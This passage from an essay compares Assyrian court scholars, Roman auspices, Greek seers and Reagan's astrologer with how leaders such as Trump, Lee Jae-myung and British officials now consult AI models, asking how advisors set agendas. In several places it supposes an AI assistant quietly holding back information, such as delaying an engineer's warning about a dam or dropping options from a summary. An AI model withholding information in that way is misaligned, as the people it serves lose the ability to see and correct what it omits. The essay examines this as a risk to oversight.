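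In a longer report in the Ancient History Sourcebook, a scholar goes through these stages with an eclipse that nobody in the king's city could see. He advises the king to write to Assur, Babylon, Nippur, Uruk and Borsippa, because somebody there may have seen it. He also recommends a *namburbi*, a ritual to undo the evil foretold by an omen. Then he writes "Let the king rejoice!", reasoning that the great gods had covered the sky over the city where the king was living because the eclipse was not aimed at him or his country.

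The scholar raised the matter, told the king where to look for evidence, proposed a response and presented it all as good news, though an anxious king might have found a hidden eclipse more alarming than a visible one. The scholar also admitted what he did not know and referred the king to people in five cities who could contradict him.

Other eclipses had more serious consequences. If the scholars decided that one threatened the king's life, he could step aside for up to a hundred days while a substitute sat on the throne to absorb the danger and then died. In 671 BC the substitute was Damqi, the son of a senior temple official in the Babylonian city of Akkad. The scholars Esarhaddon paid to watch the sky had raised the question of whether he should step aside without being asked.

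The scholars also gave advice that did not come from omens. State Archives of Assyria online's *Letters from Assyrian and Babylonian Scholars* (2014) includes a letter from Bel-ushezib, a Babylonian in Esarhaddon's inner circle, about a campaign in Mannea, in north-western Iran. He begins with a shooting star that foretold the fall of the enemy's army, then turns to tactics. If the king has ordered an invasion, the cavalry and professional soldiers should raid the countryside while the chariots hold the pass. The whole army should not go in yet, because the Cimmerians, a nomadic people who had promised to stay out of it, might be lying. If several raids pass without a Cimmerian attack, the main force can advance on the cities. He adds that he does not know the routes in and out of the country, and that the king should ask somebody who does.

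The shooting star was an omen only of victory, but it gave Bel-ushezib an occasion to write. He replaced the single option of full invasion with a staged plan, based on a political judgement about the Cimmerians that he could have made without observing the sky.

### Questions put to the sun god

When the court wanted a decision, it instead had a diviner put a written question to Shamash, the sun god. The diviner sacrificed a ram, examined its organs and counted the favourable and unfavourable marks. The total gave a yes or no answer.

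Esarhaddon asked one of these questions about Bartatua, king of the Scythians, mounted warriors from the north. The blog *Who Will Appear Before the City?* reproduces a translation. The question is whether Bartatua will keep the treaty, speak honest words of peace and do whatever pleases the king of Assyria if Esarhaddon gives him a royal daughter in marriage. The diviner asks Shamash to place a firm positive answer in the ram and to disregard any muddle in how he has spoken the question.

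Before consulting Shamash, the court had identified the Scythians as a problem, thought of a marriage and decided what would count as success. Shamash could not reply that a different princess, or a war, would be better. When Esarhaddon wanted new statues of gods, he also set the options in advance, much as the Athenians did. He asked whether the workshop should be in Assur, Babylon or Nineveh, and the answer was Assur. He also gave his diviners lists of craftsmen to choose from.

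Anyone who controlled the diviner could choose the question. A Babylonian named Kudurru told Esarhaddon that a court official had taken him to a temple and made him ask whether the chief eunuch would become king. Kudurru had answered yes, but he assured Esarhaddon that the divination was a complete fraud and that he had been thinking only of staying alive.

The two procedures could work together. Ashurbanipal says in his inscriptions that a goddess, the Lady of Kidmuri, constantly sent him orders, through dreams and prophets, to restore her rites. Before acting, he asked Shamash and Adad, the storm god, who gave him a firm yes. A royal inscription was unlikely to record a no, so this doesn't show how often the check stopped anything. But it describes a sensible arrangement, in which others could raise a matter with the king and he then checked it through a procedure where he controlled the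 question.

### Whether the limits held

In principle, a court scholar could raise a matter only if a sign had occurred and the omen literature gave it a meaning. His colleagues knew the same literature and watched the same sky. An AI advisor with access to a minister's mail needs neither a sign nor a text, and can put anything it finds, or fails to find, at the top of her morning list. If the restrictions worked in practice, the court scholars would be a weak precedent for such an advisor.

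The requirement for a sign was loose, because almost anything could be one. One tablet of earthly omens covered falcons seen during military campaigns. A falcon that lost its prey to another meant a death. Thunder in the month of Nisan meant a smaller harvest. A scholar who wanted to write to the king could probably find an occasion in most weeks, and he decided which occasions were worth a letter.

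Scholars could also draw on omens from outside the written series. Ishtar-shumu-eresh, a leading astrologer, once warned the king not to go outdoors on an evil day because of the movement of Mars, and openly added that the omen came from the oral tradition of the masters. Some letters cited no omens at all. When Esarhaddon had eaten nothing for days, two of his astrologers begged his pardon and asked whether one day of moping was not enough.

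Scholars sometimes cited prophecies to support their own advice. Nabu-nadin-shumi, the exorcist who had been out of reach in Kalhu, recommended banishing a man on the basis of a message from the goddess Ishtar. Bel-ushezib complained early in the reign that Esarhaddon favoured prophets over him, but a few years later he quoted a prophecy that supported rebuilding Babylon, the chief city of his homeland.

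The shared sky was a more serious constraint, because rivals at court could check a false sighting and would enjoy exposing it. More than one report survives from 15 March 669 BC, so the king could compare them. When somebody told him that Venus had become visible, another astrologer wrote that it had not, and called the man an ignoramus and a cheat.

Leaving out a bad sign was safer, especially if the rival scholars agreed to do it. Bel-ushezib told Esarhaddon that under his father, Sennacherib, a man called Kalbu had made a pact with the astrologers and diviners. If a bad sign occurred, they would tell the king only that it was obscure. Sennacherib, who elsewhere describes separating his diviners into groups before an inquiry, apparently did not find out for some time. Bel-ushezib was ambitious and was accusing others of dishonesty, so his account needs some caution, but he expected Esarhaddon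 to find it plausible. Having many scholars watch the same sky should have kept the king informed, but it could not do so if they all agreed to keep quiet about an eclipse.

Prophets had fewer constraints than scholars because they needed neither an eclipse nor a tablet to raise a matter. One prophetess demanded the royal throne for use elsewhere, probably in the substitute-king ritual. Another said that some of a goddess's property had gone to Egyptians and had to be returned. According to a prophecy delivered near the city of Harran, the family of Sennacherib would perish and a man called Sasi would be king. This prophecy was part of the background to a conspiracy that Radner reconstructs in *The Trials of Esarhaddon*. The conspiracy ended with the mass execution of members of the Assyrian elite in 670 BC. Esarhaddon had foreseen the danger, and the oaths he imposed in 672 BC to secure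 the succession obliged people to report any hostile word they heard from a prophet.

The limits therefore constrained what a scholar could claim to have seen fairly well, but they were poor at constraining what he chose to mention and how he interpreted it, which matter more for agenda-setting. Nineveh does offer a precedent for an advisor who raises matters unasked, contrary to the claim that divination offers almost none. Esarhaddon's scholars wrote to him year after year, knew his moods and illnesses, and raised matters he had not thought of. They sometimes changed his options too, as Bel-ushezib did over Mannea, although the court still drew up the proposal on large questions such as the Scythian marriage.

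An AI advisor can raise more matters than the court scholars could, and fewer people are in a position to check it. The letters that survive from Nineveh average one a week, while an assistant can send a minister a list every morning and alerts all day. The scholars' rivals could look for Venus themselves. An assistant works from the minister's own mail and files, which nobody else sees unless her staff read them too.

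## Diviners who controlled when business could be done

Esarhaddon's scholars could raise a new matter with the king, but they could not forbid him to act. In the Roman Republic, an official who watched the sky for omens could stop an assembly from voting on a law, even if he had no alternative to propose.

Negative agenda power is the ability to delay or block a decision without proposing one. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, political scientists who study the United States Congress, contrast it with positive agenda power, the ability to get a proposal to a vote. Suppose poor citizens currently get no public land, an assembly is ready to give them 100 square miles, and one official thinks 40 would be right. He blocks the vote, because 100 is 60 more than he wants, while none is only 40 less. He does not get his 40, because he cannot put that figure to a vote.

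In general he will block whenever the status quo (*q*) is closer to what he wants (*b*) than the majority's choice (*m*) is, or |*q* − *b*| < |*m* − *b*|. This assumes that the status quo stays the same while he blocks, which is not always true in politics and is seldom true in war.

### Who could stop a Roman assembly

Before a Roman magistrate (an elected official) held an assembly or fought a battle, he had to take the auspices, which meant asking Jupiter for signs of approval. Patricians, the old noble families, had once claimed this right for themselves. In *Ab urbe condita*, the historian Livy gives one of them a speech warning that creating plebeian consuls would take the auspices away from the only people who could possess them. The patricians lost that argument, and by the first century BC both patrician and plebeian magistrates took auspices.

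A magistrate could also watch the sky to learn what Jupiter thought of somebody else's assembly. He looked for lightning from a place that an augur had consecrated. If he saw a bad omen, he reported it in person to the presiding magistrate before the assembly opened, a step called *obnuntiatio*. The presiding magistrate was then supposed to send the voters home, but the omen applied only to that day.

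The Romans considered lightning on the left an excellent omen for everything except holding an assembly. Cicero, in *On Divination*, suggests that earlier Romans made this exception for political reasons. They wanted grounds for not holding assemblies, and the rule let the leading men of the state judge whether a vote was valid.

The two consuls, the chief magistrates of each year, took care to protect their own assemblies. When they set the date for the assembly that elected senior officials, they forbade minor magistrates to watch the sky, using an old formula preserved in Université Grenoble Alpes' *Edict of the Consuls on Magisterial Auspices*. A consul could not use this formula against his fellow consul.

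The augurs were a separate college of priests who held office for life and advised on the rules. Most were also working politicians. Cicero had recently become an augur when he wrote *de Legibus* (*On Laws*), and at 2.31 he makes the office's powers sound almost unlimited. In his account, an augur could dismiss an assembly that the highest officials had called, or cancel what it had already done. An augur could also end any business by saying *alio die* ("on another day"), and could make consuls resign.

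Driediger-Murphy (2011), in *Human Will and Divine Will in Roman Divination*, calls this passage general and exaggerated. Cicero's account in *Philippics* 2.81 is narrower: augurs could only make announcements, while consuls and other magistrates could also watch for signs whenever they chose. An augur at an assembly therefore had to wait for thunder rather than look for it.

Still, the claim about consuls had a precedent. In 163 BC Tiberius Gracchus, who had presided over the consular elections, realised that he had left out part of the auspices. He wrote to the augurs, they told the Senate, and both new consuls resigned. The augurs' ruling mattered a great deal, but the process began with Gracchus's confession and needed the Senate to complete it.

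Cicero wrote the *Philippics* passage to ridicule Mark Antony, who was consul and augur in 44 BC. Antony had announced on 1 January that he would use the auspices to block or invalidate the election of a rival, Dolabella. He let the voting finish and then said "*alio die*" ("on another day"). Cicero asked how anyone could know about a bad omen months ahead unless he had already decided to watch the sky, which Antony never claimed to have done. After Caesar's murder, Antony found it convenient to accept Dolabella as his colleague despite the bad omen.

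Most modern scholars think Romans expected officials to make omens up. According to Dickinson College Commentaries' *Antony's Fake Auspices*, Romans felt that an augur created a prohibitive sign by announcing it. Driediger-Murphy disagrees and revives an idea from 1744 that watching for omens was enough to stop the assembly, because the gods had not yet finished answering. Dio, a Roman historian of the third century AD, seems to support her. He writes that people who wanted to obstruct a vote would announce that they were going to look for omens that day, though he admits he cannot explain the custom. The obvious objection is that the presiding magistrate had already taken his own auspices, so the gods had answered him.

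The dispute matters less for agenda-setting than for Roman religion. On both accounts, a single official chose whether to watch for omens and on which day, and he could stop a vote that a majority wanted.

### The Sibylline Books

The Senate kept much tighter control over the Sibylline Books, a collection of Greek verse prophecies. The priests in charge of the Books could not open them without the Senate's order. When somebody reported a prodigy, such as a rain of stones, the senators first decided whether it concerned the state. If they were worried enough, they sent the priests to the Books. The priests then recommended a response, usually sacrifices or a new cult, and the Senate voted on it.

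Early in 44 BC a rumour spread that one of the priests was about to tell the Senate that Romans must call Caesar king if they wanted to be safe. Cicero thought the verses in the Books were so vague that they would fit any person at any date, and he supported the restriction because anybody free to open the Books could find what he wanted in them. He preferred to keep them shut away and use them to get rid of religious fears rather than create new ones. Many modern historians similarly think that consultations calmed the public and gave authority to what the Senate had decided. Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow accept that we can learn something from such explanations, but think they overlook what ancient people believed they were doing.

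A verse from the Sibylline Books once led the Senate to drop an option it was considering. In 56 BC, after lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests produced a verse advising Romans to be friendly to a king of Egypt who asked for help, but not to send him a large force. Ptolemy XII, whose subjects had driven him out, was asking Rome for such a force. A tribune made the priests read the verse to the people before the Senate had agreed to release it. The Senate gave up the idea of an army but kept arguing about who should escort the king home. Cicero wrote to a friend that the senators had accepted the oracle because they resented the king's bribes, not out of piety. In 55 BC a Roman governor nevertheless took Ptolemy home with an army.

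### Bibulus watches the sky

The consuls of 59 BC were Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, who opposed nearly everything Caesar wanted. Caesar, supported by Pompey and Crassus, proposed to distribute public land. Bibulus's father-in-law, Cato, talked at such length in the Senate that Caesar took the bill straight to the people. On the day of the vote, Bibulus forced his way through the crowded Forum to the platform, either to speak against the bill or to report a bad omen (ancient writers differ). Caesar's supporters threw him off the platform and attacked his escort. The law passed, and the next day Bibulus asked the Senate to annul it, without success.

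Later Bibulus shut himself in his house for eight months, according to Plutarch. In the usual account, given in *Attempts at Rescinding Caesar's Bills of 59 B.C* (1977), he issued edict after edict from there, declaring that he would watch the sky until the end of the year. The edicts also declared that any legislation in the meantime would be illegal, but Caesar went on legislating.

Vaahtera (2022), in *Bibulus and the Hieromenia of 59 BC*, argues that Bibulus's edicts about omens are a myth. He accepts that Bibulus watched the sky while he was still going to the Forum, but argues that a consul could not do so properly from a private house and had to report in person. Cicero's letters mention edicts by Bibulus that year without connecting them with omens.

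Vaahtera thinks Bibulus had found a better way to block Caesar's bills, which was to postpone the elections. A second-century BC law forbade anyone to put a bill to the people between the announcement of an election and the vote. Bibulus announced the elections early and then kept postponing them, finally to 18 October, so Caesar could not put bills to a vote on the days in between. The postponements are certain, because Cicero reports them. Vaahtera infers that the ban lasted all those months, but another historian, Jerzy Linderski, believed that it covered only the 24 days before an election. Vaahtera's best evidence is that the tribune Clodius passed a law the next year to open more days for legislation.

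On either account Caesar ignored the obstruction, and Rome had no court that could immediately strike down a law. In *The Leges Clodiae and Obnuntiatio*, Mitchell (1986) finds no documented case before 59 BC of a magistrate blocking an assembly by watching the sky. He infers that magistrates had used this tactic sparingly and that Caesar's open defiance of it was probably also new. If so, the veto had depended on restraint that neither side showed in 59 BC.

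But Bibulus did Caesar some damage. In 58 BC Clodius, who had temporarily fallen out with Caesar, brought Bibulus and several augurs before public meetings. The augurs said that nobody could lawfully do business with the people when someone had been watching the sky, and Bibulus said that he had been. No ancient writer mentions what he saw. Driediger-Murphy notes that the argument was always over whether he had been watching at all. Nobody had formally established this, because he had not delivered the notice in person. When people asked Pompey about it, he replied that it had not been his business to inquire. The Senate never annulled Caesar's laws, but they remained open to challenge for years. Suetonius mentions a theory that Caesar started the civil war of 49 BC partly because he feared answering for what he had done as consul in defiance of the auspices.

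The veto worked better for men who could reach the right person in time. In November 57 BC the tribune Milo wanted to stop an election that Clodius expected to win. The consul Metellus Nepos, who was to preside, hurried towards the voting ground by back lanes to avoid Milo. Milo caught up with him and reported a bad omen, and there was no vote that day. Milo also had a large armed gang. Clodius won the election two months later.

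### The eclipse at Syracuse

Greek seers on campaign could delay an army even when it urgently needed to move. In the summer of 413 BC an Athenian force was besieging Syracuse, in Sicily, and losing. Many of the men were ill, and the enemy had just received reinforcements. The general Demosthenes had been arguing for withdrawal, but his colleague Nicias had resisted, partly because he expected the Athenians at home to condemn the generals for leaving. Nicias now gave in, and they secretly told the fleet to get ready. On the night of 27 August, when everything was ready, there was an eclipse of the moon.

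Thucydides writes that most of the Athenians begged their generals to wait. Nicias, whom he considered too fond of divination, refused even to discuss moving until they had waited the "thrice nine days" that the seers prescribed. Before the 27 days were up, the Syracusans had defeated the Athenian fleet and blocked the mouth of the harbour. The army tried to escape overland, but the Syracusans destroyed it. They executed both generals and held at least seven thousand prisoners in stone quarries.

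The seers had recommended that the army stay in Sicily for only a set number of days. But its position worsened each day, and because of the delay, the army eventually could no longer leave by sea.

Other seers might have read the eclipse differently. Plutarch says that Nicias's own seer, Stilbides, who used to calm his fears, had recently died. He also quotes Philochorus, the historian who recorded Apollo's answer about the sacred land and who was a seer himself. Philochorus thought the eclipse was a good sign for men trying to slip away, because they needed the dark. According to Plutarch, people usually took precautions for only three days after such an event. A longer wait may well have appealed to Nicias, who had not wanted to go home.

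### An astrologer and the president's diary

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot and nearly killed President Ronald Reagan. His wife, Nancy, asked Joan Quigley, an astrologer in San Francisco, whether she could have foreseen it. Quigley said yes, and for the next seven years she advised on the president's schedule by telephone for a monthly fee.

The public learned of this in 1988 from the memoir of Donald Regan, who had been White House chief of staff until Nancy Reagan helped push him out the year before. She replied in her own memoir in 1989, and Quigley answered both with a book of her own in 1990. Regan had a grudge, Nancy Reagan was embarrassed, and Quigley felt she had not received the credit she deserved.

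Accounts differ on how often Nancy Reagan and Quigley spoke. *First Lady Castigated in Regan Book*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Regan's book described Nancy Reagan telephoning her astrologer every Saturday from Camp David, the president's country retreat. A year later Regan (1989), in *Donald Regan’s 1989 Review of Nancy Reagan’s Memoir*, called astrology a "daily, sometimes hourly" factor in the schedule. Both statements could be true, since a weekly call could affect every day's planning. The Hoover Institution, which holds Quigley's papers, describes her advice as "nearly daily", and Talking Points Memo, citing Quigley's obituary in the *New York Times*, gives two or three conversations a day. Nancy Reagan's spokeswoman played the contact down in May 1988, saying that the consultations had tapered off and that Nancy Reagan had not spoken to the astrologer for a couple of months.

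They agreed that Quigley influenced timing. Regan kept a calendar on his desk with good days in green and bad days in red. The Paris Review's *Joan Quigley, Ronald Reagan's Guide to the Stars* (2018) prints his list for early 1986, and every entry is a warning, such as "very bad", "no public exposure" or "stay home". Between 7 and 27 March, only the 26th has no warning.

Quigley claimed more. The Los Angeles Times' *Nancy Reagan turned to astrology in White House to protect her husband* (2016) quotes a passage in which she takes responsibility for timing all press conferences, most speeches, and the takeoffs and landings of the president's aircraft. Nancy Reagan conceded that astrology was a factor in the schedule but said it was never the only one. The Los Angeles Times' *First Lady Sought ‘Safety’ in the Stars* (1988) reports that she told an interviewer that year she would ask whether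 a Wednesday was better than a Tuesday for a trip. If that was typical, she had already settled on the trip and the possible days before she called.

Some of the individual claims are doubtful. Regan and Quigley both said that Quigley had chosen the time of the president's cancer surgery in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a letter in which the president's doctor denied this and said that astrology never came up in the conversation he witnessed between the Reagans about the date.

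The three accounts disagree about policy. Nancy Reagan wrote of astrology that "no political decision was ever based on it". According to CBS News' *Reagan Astrologer, Joan Quigley, Dies At 87* (2014), Quigley said she told Nancy Reagan that the president's "evil empire" attitude had to go before he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985. She also took credit for helping to shape his plans for weapons in space, according to Publishers Weekly's *What Does Joan Say?*. Kirkus Reviews (1990) pointed out that she offered no documents for her claims, only Regan's remark that whoever controls the president's schedule controls the workings of the presidency. Quigley spoke to the president only once, briefly, at a dinner.

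Regan is the most useful witness here because he had every reason to accuse Quigley of meddling in policy, yet he wrote that she seemed to have been interested only in astrology. He complained that timing cannot be separated from policy, and he had a point. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as using the calendar to remember when it was propitious to "commence negotiations with a foreign power", and an astrologer who can delay a negotiation affects it even if she has no opinion about arms control. Quigley's influence on dates is therefore well established, and some effect on policy through those dates is likely, but the only evidence that she changed the president's mind about the Soviet Union is her own claim.

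These diviners had more influence over timing than over the other four steps in agenda-setting. At Rome a delay could also stop a bill altogether, since a magistrate's year in office might end with no successor willing to take it up. The options usually came from someone else. Caesar drafted the land law, the generals at Syracuse planned the retreat, and Nancy Reagan chose between two weekdays. The verse about Egypt is the clearest exception, but even there the Senate had its own reasons for not sending an army.

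Bibulus and Milo were politicians who used omens against opponents, so they are a poor match for an AI advisor. Quigley is a closer match because she advised privately and on call. Metellus knew who had stopped his election and could summon the voters again. Regan rearranged the president's trips for some time before a colleague told him why the dates kept changing, but he could see that they had changed. A minister whose assistant holds back the engineer's letter about the dam until next month has no earlier date to compare.

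## How leaders and their staff consult AI now

The minister with the old dam and the assistant that writes her morning list are imaginary. Real leaders seldom describe how they use AI. When reporters on Air Force One asked President Donald Trump about it, he said he used AI but did not want to say how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

Most of the evidence on how leaders use AI comes from an anonymous official, a president's social media post, a freedom of information request, some staff surveys and a few accidental disclosures. This makes it hard to check whether leaders consult AI advisors constantly, or whether these advisors shape what leaders consider.

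### Trump asks Grok about Venezuela

In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, met Trump in the Oval Office. Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a profile in TIME magazine, made the meeting public ten months later. According to a summary of the profile, Bot Mutiny's *Before the Venezuela Raid, Trump Asked Musk's Grok How Venezuelans Would React* (2026), Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

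The account of the exchange comes from one unnamed official who was in the room, and TIME's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Știrile ProTV's *Dezvăluire Time* points out that nothing in TIME's account indicates that Grok recommended the capture. The headline of Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion* therefore goes well beyond what the official described. Four weeks later, The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reported that two congressmen had demanded that the White House keep its chatbot records, and noted that no evidence had emerged that Grok determined the operation.

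Grok almost certainly did not put the capture of Maduro on Trump's agenda, because Trump's officials had already been working for months to remove Maduro. A small CIA team began tracking Maduro's movements in August 2025, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). CNN's sources, in a report carried by KEYT, said the plan to remove him was in motion before the first American strike on a Venezuelan boat in early September. On 15 October Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela, but would not say whether the aim was to overthrow Maduro, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026). General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said his forces had rehearsed for months and were "set" by early December, Fortune (2026) reported. CNN's sources said preparations for the raid itself began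 in mid-December, which is hard to reconcile with Caine's account, but on either account there was little left for a chatbot to suggest.

Grok may still have influenced the answer. RNZ (2026) reports that Trump had at times worried about unintended consequences and a long war, and that he approved the operation only in the days before Christmas. A forecast of cheering crowds might have eased those worries. Știrile ProTV places the meeting about a month before the raid, which would put it before the approval, though the dating is rough. Trump could also have heard the same forecast from his own staff, who didn't need a chatbot to know that Maduro was unpopular.

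He asked only how people would react to the capture, not who would govern Venezuela afterwards or how many people would die in the raid. Truthout cites Venezuelan officials who put the dead at 100, and recent polls that found deep dissatisfaction with Trump and with the leadership he installed. Grok's forecast about the celebrations was correct but, like Apollo's reply to Xenophon, it answered only the question asked.

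A conversation lasting hours could have included much more than this. Grok's replies might have moved Trump from one subject to another, as the Azande diviner's extra question did with Banda, and a witness who remembered one striking question might not have noticed. Without the full exchange, nobody can tell whether Trump came to the meeting with the Venezuela question or something on the screen prompted it.

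### Lee Jae-myung asks Gemini

On 21 October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, posted a text on X headed "I asked Gemini". (Gemini is Google's AI model.) Earlier that month his government had replaced the prosecutors' office with two new bodies, one to investigate serious crimes and one to bring cases to court. The head of the investigating agency had just attended a cabinet meeting. The opposition objected that the agency's head should keep away from the president and his ministers because the agency might have to investigate them. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), heads of investigative bodies had not usually attended cabinet meetings, but Lee had been calling since January for them to do so.

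聯合新聞網's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026), a report from Taiwan, reproduces the post. The text cites the constitutional article that gives executive power to a government headed by the president, and several articles of the Government Organization Act, under which he directs every central agency. It calls the critics' argument sophistry but does not mention their main objection, political neutrality, so it reads more like a brief for one side than an answer to an open question.

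The post also leaves out whatever Lee typed to get this text, just as the Delphic record mostly leaves out the questions.

Opposition politicians then consulted Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could make them look less independent. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won published a similar response and accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Segye Ilbo's *이준석 “대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸면 되지 않나” 한동훈 “제미나이 할아버지를 데려와도 안 돼* reports that Park Soo-young said it was well known that Gemini gives people the answer they want if they press it hard enough.

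If Na was right, Lee did what Agesipolis had done when he asked Apollo only whether he agreed with Zeus. But she could not prove it without seeing his question, and there are more innocent explanations. Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, have noted that a chatbot can respond differently even to identical questions. The politicians also seem to have asked different questions, one about whether the law allows the president to invite an agency head and the other about whether the invitation will make the agency look partisan, so Gemini could have been right both times.

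Anyone with Lee's wording could test the charge by asking Gemini his question and Kim's a hundred times each. Chance would explain the disagreement if the answers to one question varied as much as the answers to both, and the wording would explain it if each question reliably produced its own answer.

Lee's account suggests that Gemini played a small part in the decision. In OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기*, he explains that he quoted Gemini to show how weak the criticism was, not because he did not know the answer. His press secretary said he had only checked facts about the law. Both had reason to play down the consultation after a rival asked why the country should not replace the president with Gemini. But the dates support them. For nine months Lee had wanted the agency heads to attend cabinet meetings, and one had already attended, so the post defended a decision he had made.

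Before he took office, Lee said that he relied on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. This is more relevant to agenda-setting than the Gemini post, because a model used in that way helps select the evidence before he has made up his mind. The post became a national argument because Lee published it, but the public doesn't normally see research of this kind.

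### Ministers with and without chatbots

Some politicians have asked AI models more open-ended questions. According to Tech.eu, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice and for podcasts he should appear on while he was Britain's technology secretary. His podcast question resembles the Greek petitioner's "which gods should I pray to?" because Kyle chose the topic but let the chatbot list the options. The answer mattered little in this case, but a minister could ask for ways to cut hospital waiting times in the same form.

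Tommy Tuberville, a United States senator, told the Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the country's two big public health insurance programmes. Somebody new to a subject does not yet know what to ask, so the first explanation he hears may affect which problems he later notices, even if all of it is true. There is no record of an oracle giving such an explanation, since petitioners had to know enough about a problem to ask about it.

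These politicians seem to use chatbots habitually but not constantly. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told Stokel-Walker for *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026) that he uses AI regularly, which could mean every hour or every week.

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and her AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took office in September 2025. A freedom of information request made in April 2026 found that neither had used ChatGPT or any other AI chatbot for ministerial business, even though their job was to promote the technology. Narayan, who had worked in Silicon Valley, has urged MPs to stop writing their speeches with ChatGPT.

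The finding is limited because both ministers use AI outside work. The Telegraph has reported that Narayan uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information in his own time. Ministers remember at work what they read at home, so the line between private and ministerial use is not very firm. But the request does show that it is not yet fair to describe ministers in general as consulting an AI advisor all day.

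The government's comment on the request matters more for agenda-setting than the finding itself. A spokesperson confirmed that the two ministers do not use chatbots for ministerial business, but said the government uses "a range of AI tools to support the work that they direct". Kendall could therefore avoid chatbots and still read documents that one had helped to write.

### What British officials use AI for

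In autumn 2025 the Civil Service People Survey, the British government's annual questionnaire for its own staff, asked about AI for the first time. A quarter of respondents said it saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton 2026, *People Survey 2025*). HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* gives the exact figure as 27 per cent of nearly 344,000 respondents. The share was higher in several departments where officials write a lot of policy advice: 57 per cent at science and technology, 54 at business and trade, 50 at the Treasury, 49 at energy and 48 at the Foreign Office.

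The survey's figure of half the Treasury measures time saved, not how often officials use AI. An official could save an hour by asking a model for one long summary or by consulting it forty times a day. Another might use it constantly and save no time. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. When the business department studied Redbox, an AI tool for officials, some tasks became quicker, but analysing data took longer. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025), a government blog post from about the time of the survey, reported that only 28 per cent of civil servants felt confident using AI at work.

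Whether the work reaches ministers matters more for agenda-setting, and the best source on this is journalism. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, drew on dozens of interviews for the New Statesman with officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of whom did not want to be named. He reports that models summarise ministers' briefings, draft emails between officials and write speeches for the House of Commons, and that text from a language model has found its way into an act of parliament. Dunn's phrase "handing over of control" is stronger than these examples justify. An official who reads the whole briefing and corrects the model's summary keeps most of the control, but sending the summary on unread lets the model determine what the minister learns, and the minister may be unable to tell which has happened.

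Redbox can summarise the recommendations in the submissions that officials write for ministers. In early 2025 it had more than 1,000 users in two departments. Jordan Urban of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued at the time in Computer Weekly's *Technology is changing and so should the civil service* that a minister could now learn about a new topic from a model as well as by commissioning an official. He said this challenges the way officials manage the flow of information to ministers. He also warned that a summary may subtly favour some political principles over others, possibly against the minister's own views. He thought models were unlikely to suggest more radical answers, because they tend to give standard ones unless the user pushes them.

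Officials also have favourite options and blind spots, and they decided what went into the red box long before they had software to help. But a thousand officials working separately are unlikely to all leave out the same thing. If they rely on the same model, they might do so without intending to, whereas Sennacherib's scholars had to make a secret pact to keep the same bad news from their king.

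### The Spending Review

The most consequential British example comes from the spending review, in which the Treasury decides how much each department may spend over several years. According to Dunn, AI helped to analyse the departments' bids for the review that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented in June 2025.

This happened at a stage when there is considerable power to set the agenda. The Institute for Government's *What is a spending review?* explains that departments send their first bids to the relevant Treasury spending team. Miller's slides on the process show Treasury officials analysing the bids and discussing them with departments before ministers negotiate. Suppose one line in a department's bid is for repairing the dam. If the analysis ranks the repair as poor value and the spending team accepts the ranking, the line may disappear before Reeves and her colleagues start to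 argue. They would then argue over a shorter list of options without knowing that anything had been removed.

This effect is possible but unconfirmed. Dunn writes that foreign-made software now helps decide how much the government spends on housing, schools and hospitals. But analysing a bid can mean anything from adding up columns to recommending cuts, and Treasury officials may have checked every result against the original bid. Departments also knew what they had asked for and had good reason to complain if a large item was missing. A small item, or one whose supporters had little influence in their own department, would be easier to lose.

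Consult, another British tool, groups public responses to government consultations by theme. Stokel-Walker reports the government's figures for a review of the water industry, in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Those 22 hours allow about a second and a half per response, so the experts must have checked a sample or looked mainly at the themes. They could have spotted a theme that made no sense, but it would have been much harder to notice, say, a few dozen letters about a cracked dam spread among three broader themes.

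The Italian Senate has described using AI to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag amendments that may be meant to stall a bill. This saves staff a lot of reading, but if the software wrongly treats two amendments as the same, senators may consider only one of them.

In the clearest case of agenda-setting in Dunn's article, a company head, rather than an AI system, presented AI to the cabinet as the solution. In November 2024, when Keir Starmer's ministers had been in office for a few months and were struggling, the science minister brought Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to a cabinet meeting. Hassabis told them that AI could make the state faster and more productive. Simon Case, then the country's most senior civil servant, told Dunn that the presentations made ministers think AI might be the way out of their problems. Within eighteen months, Reeves had made rapid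 adoption of AI one of three priorities for economic growth.

### How staff use comes to light

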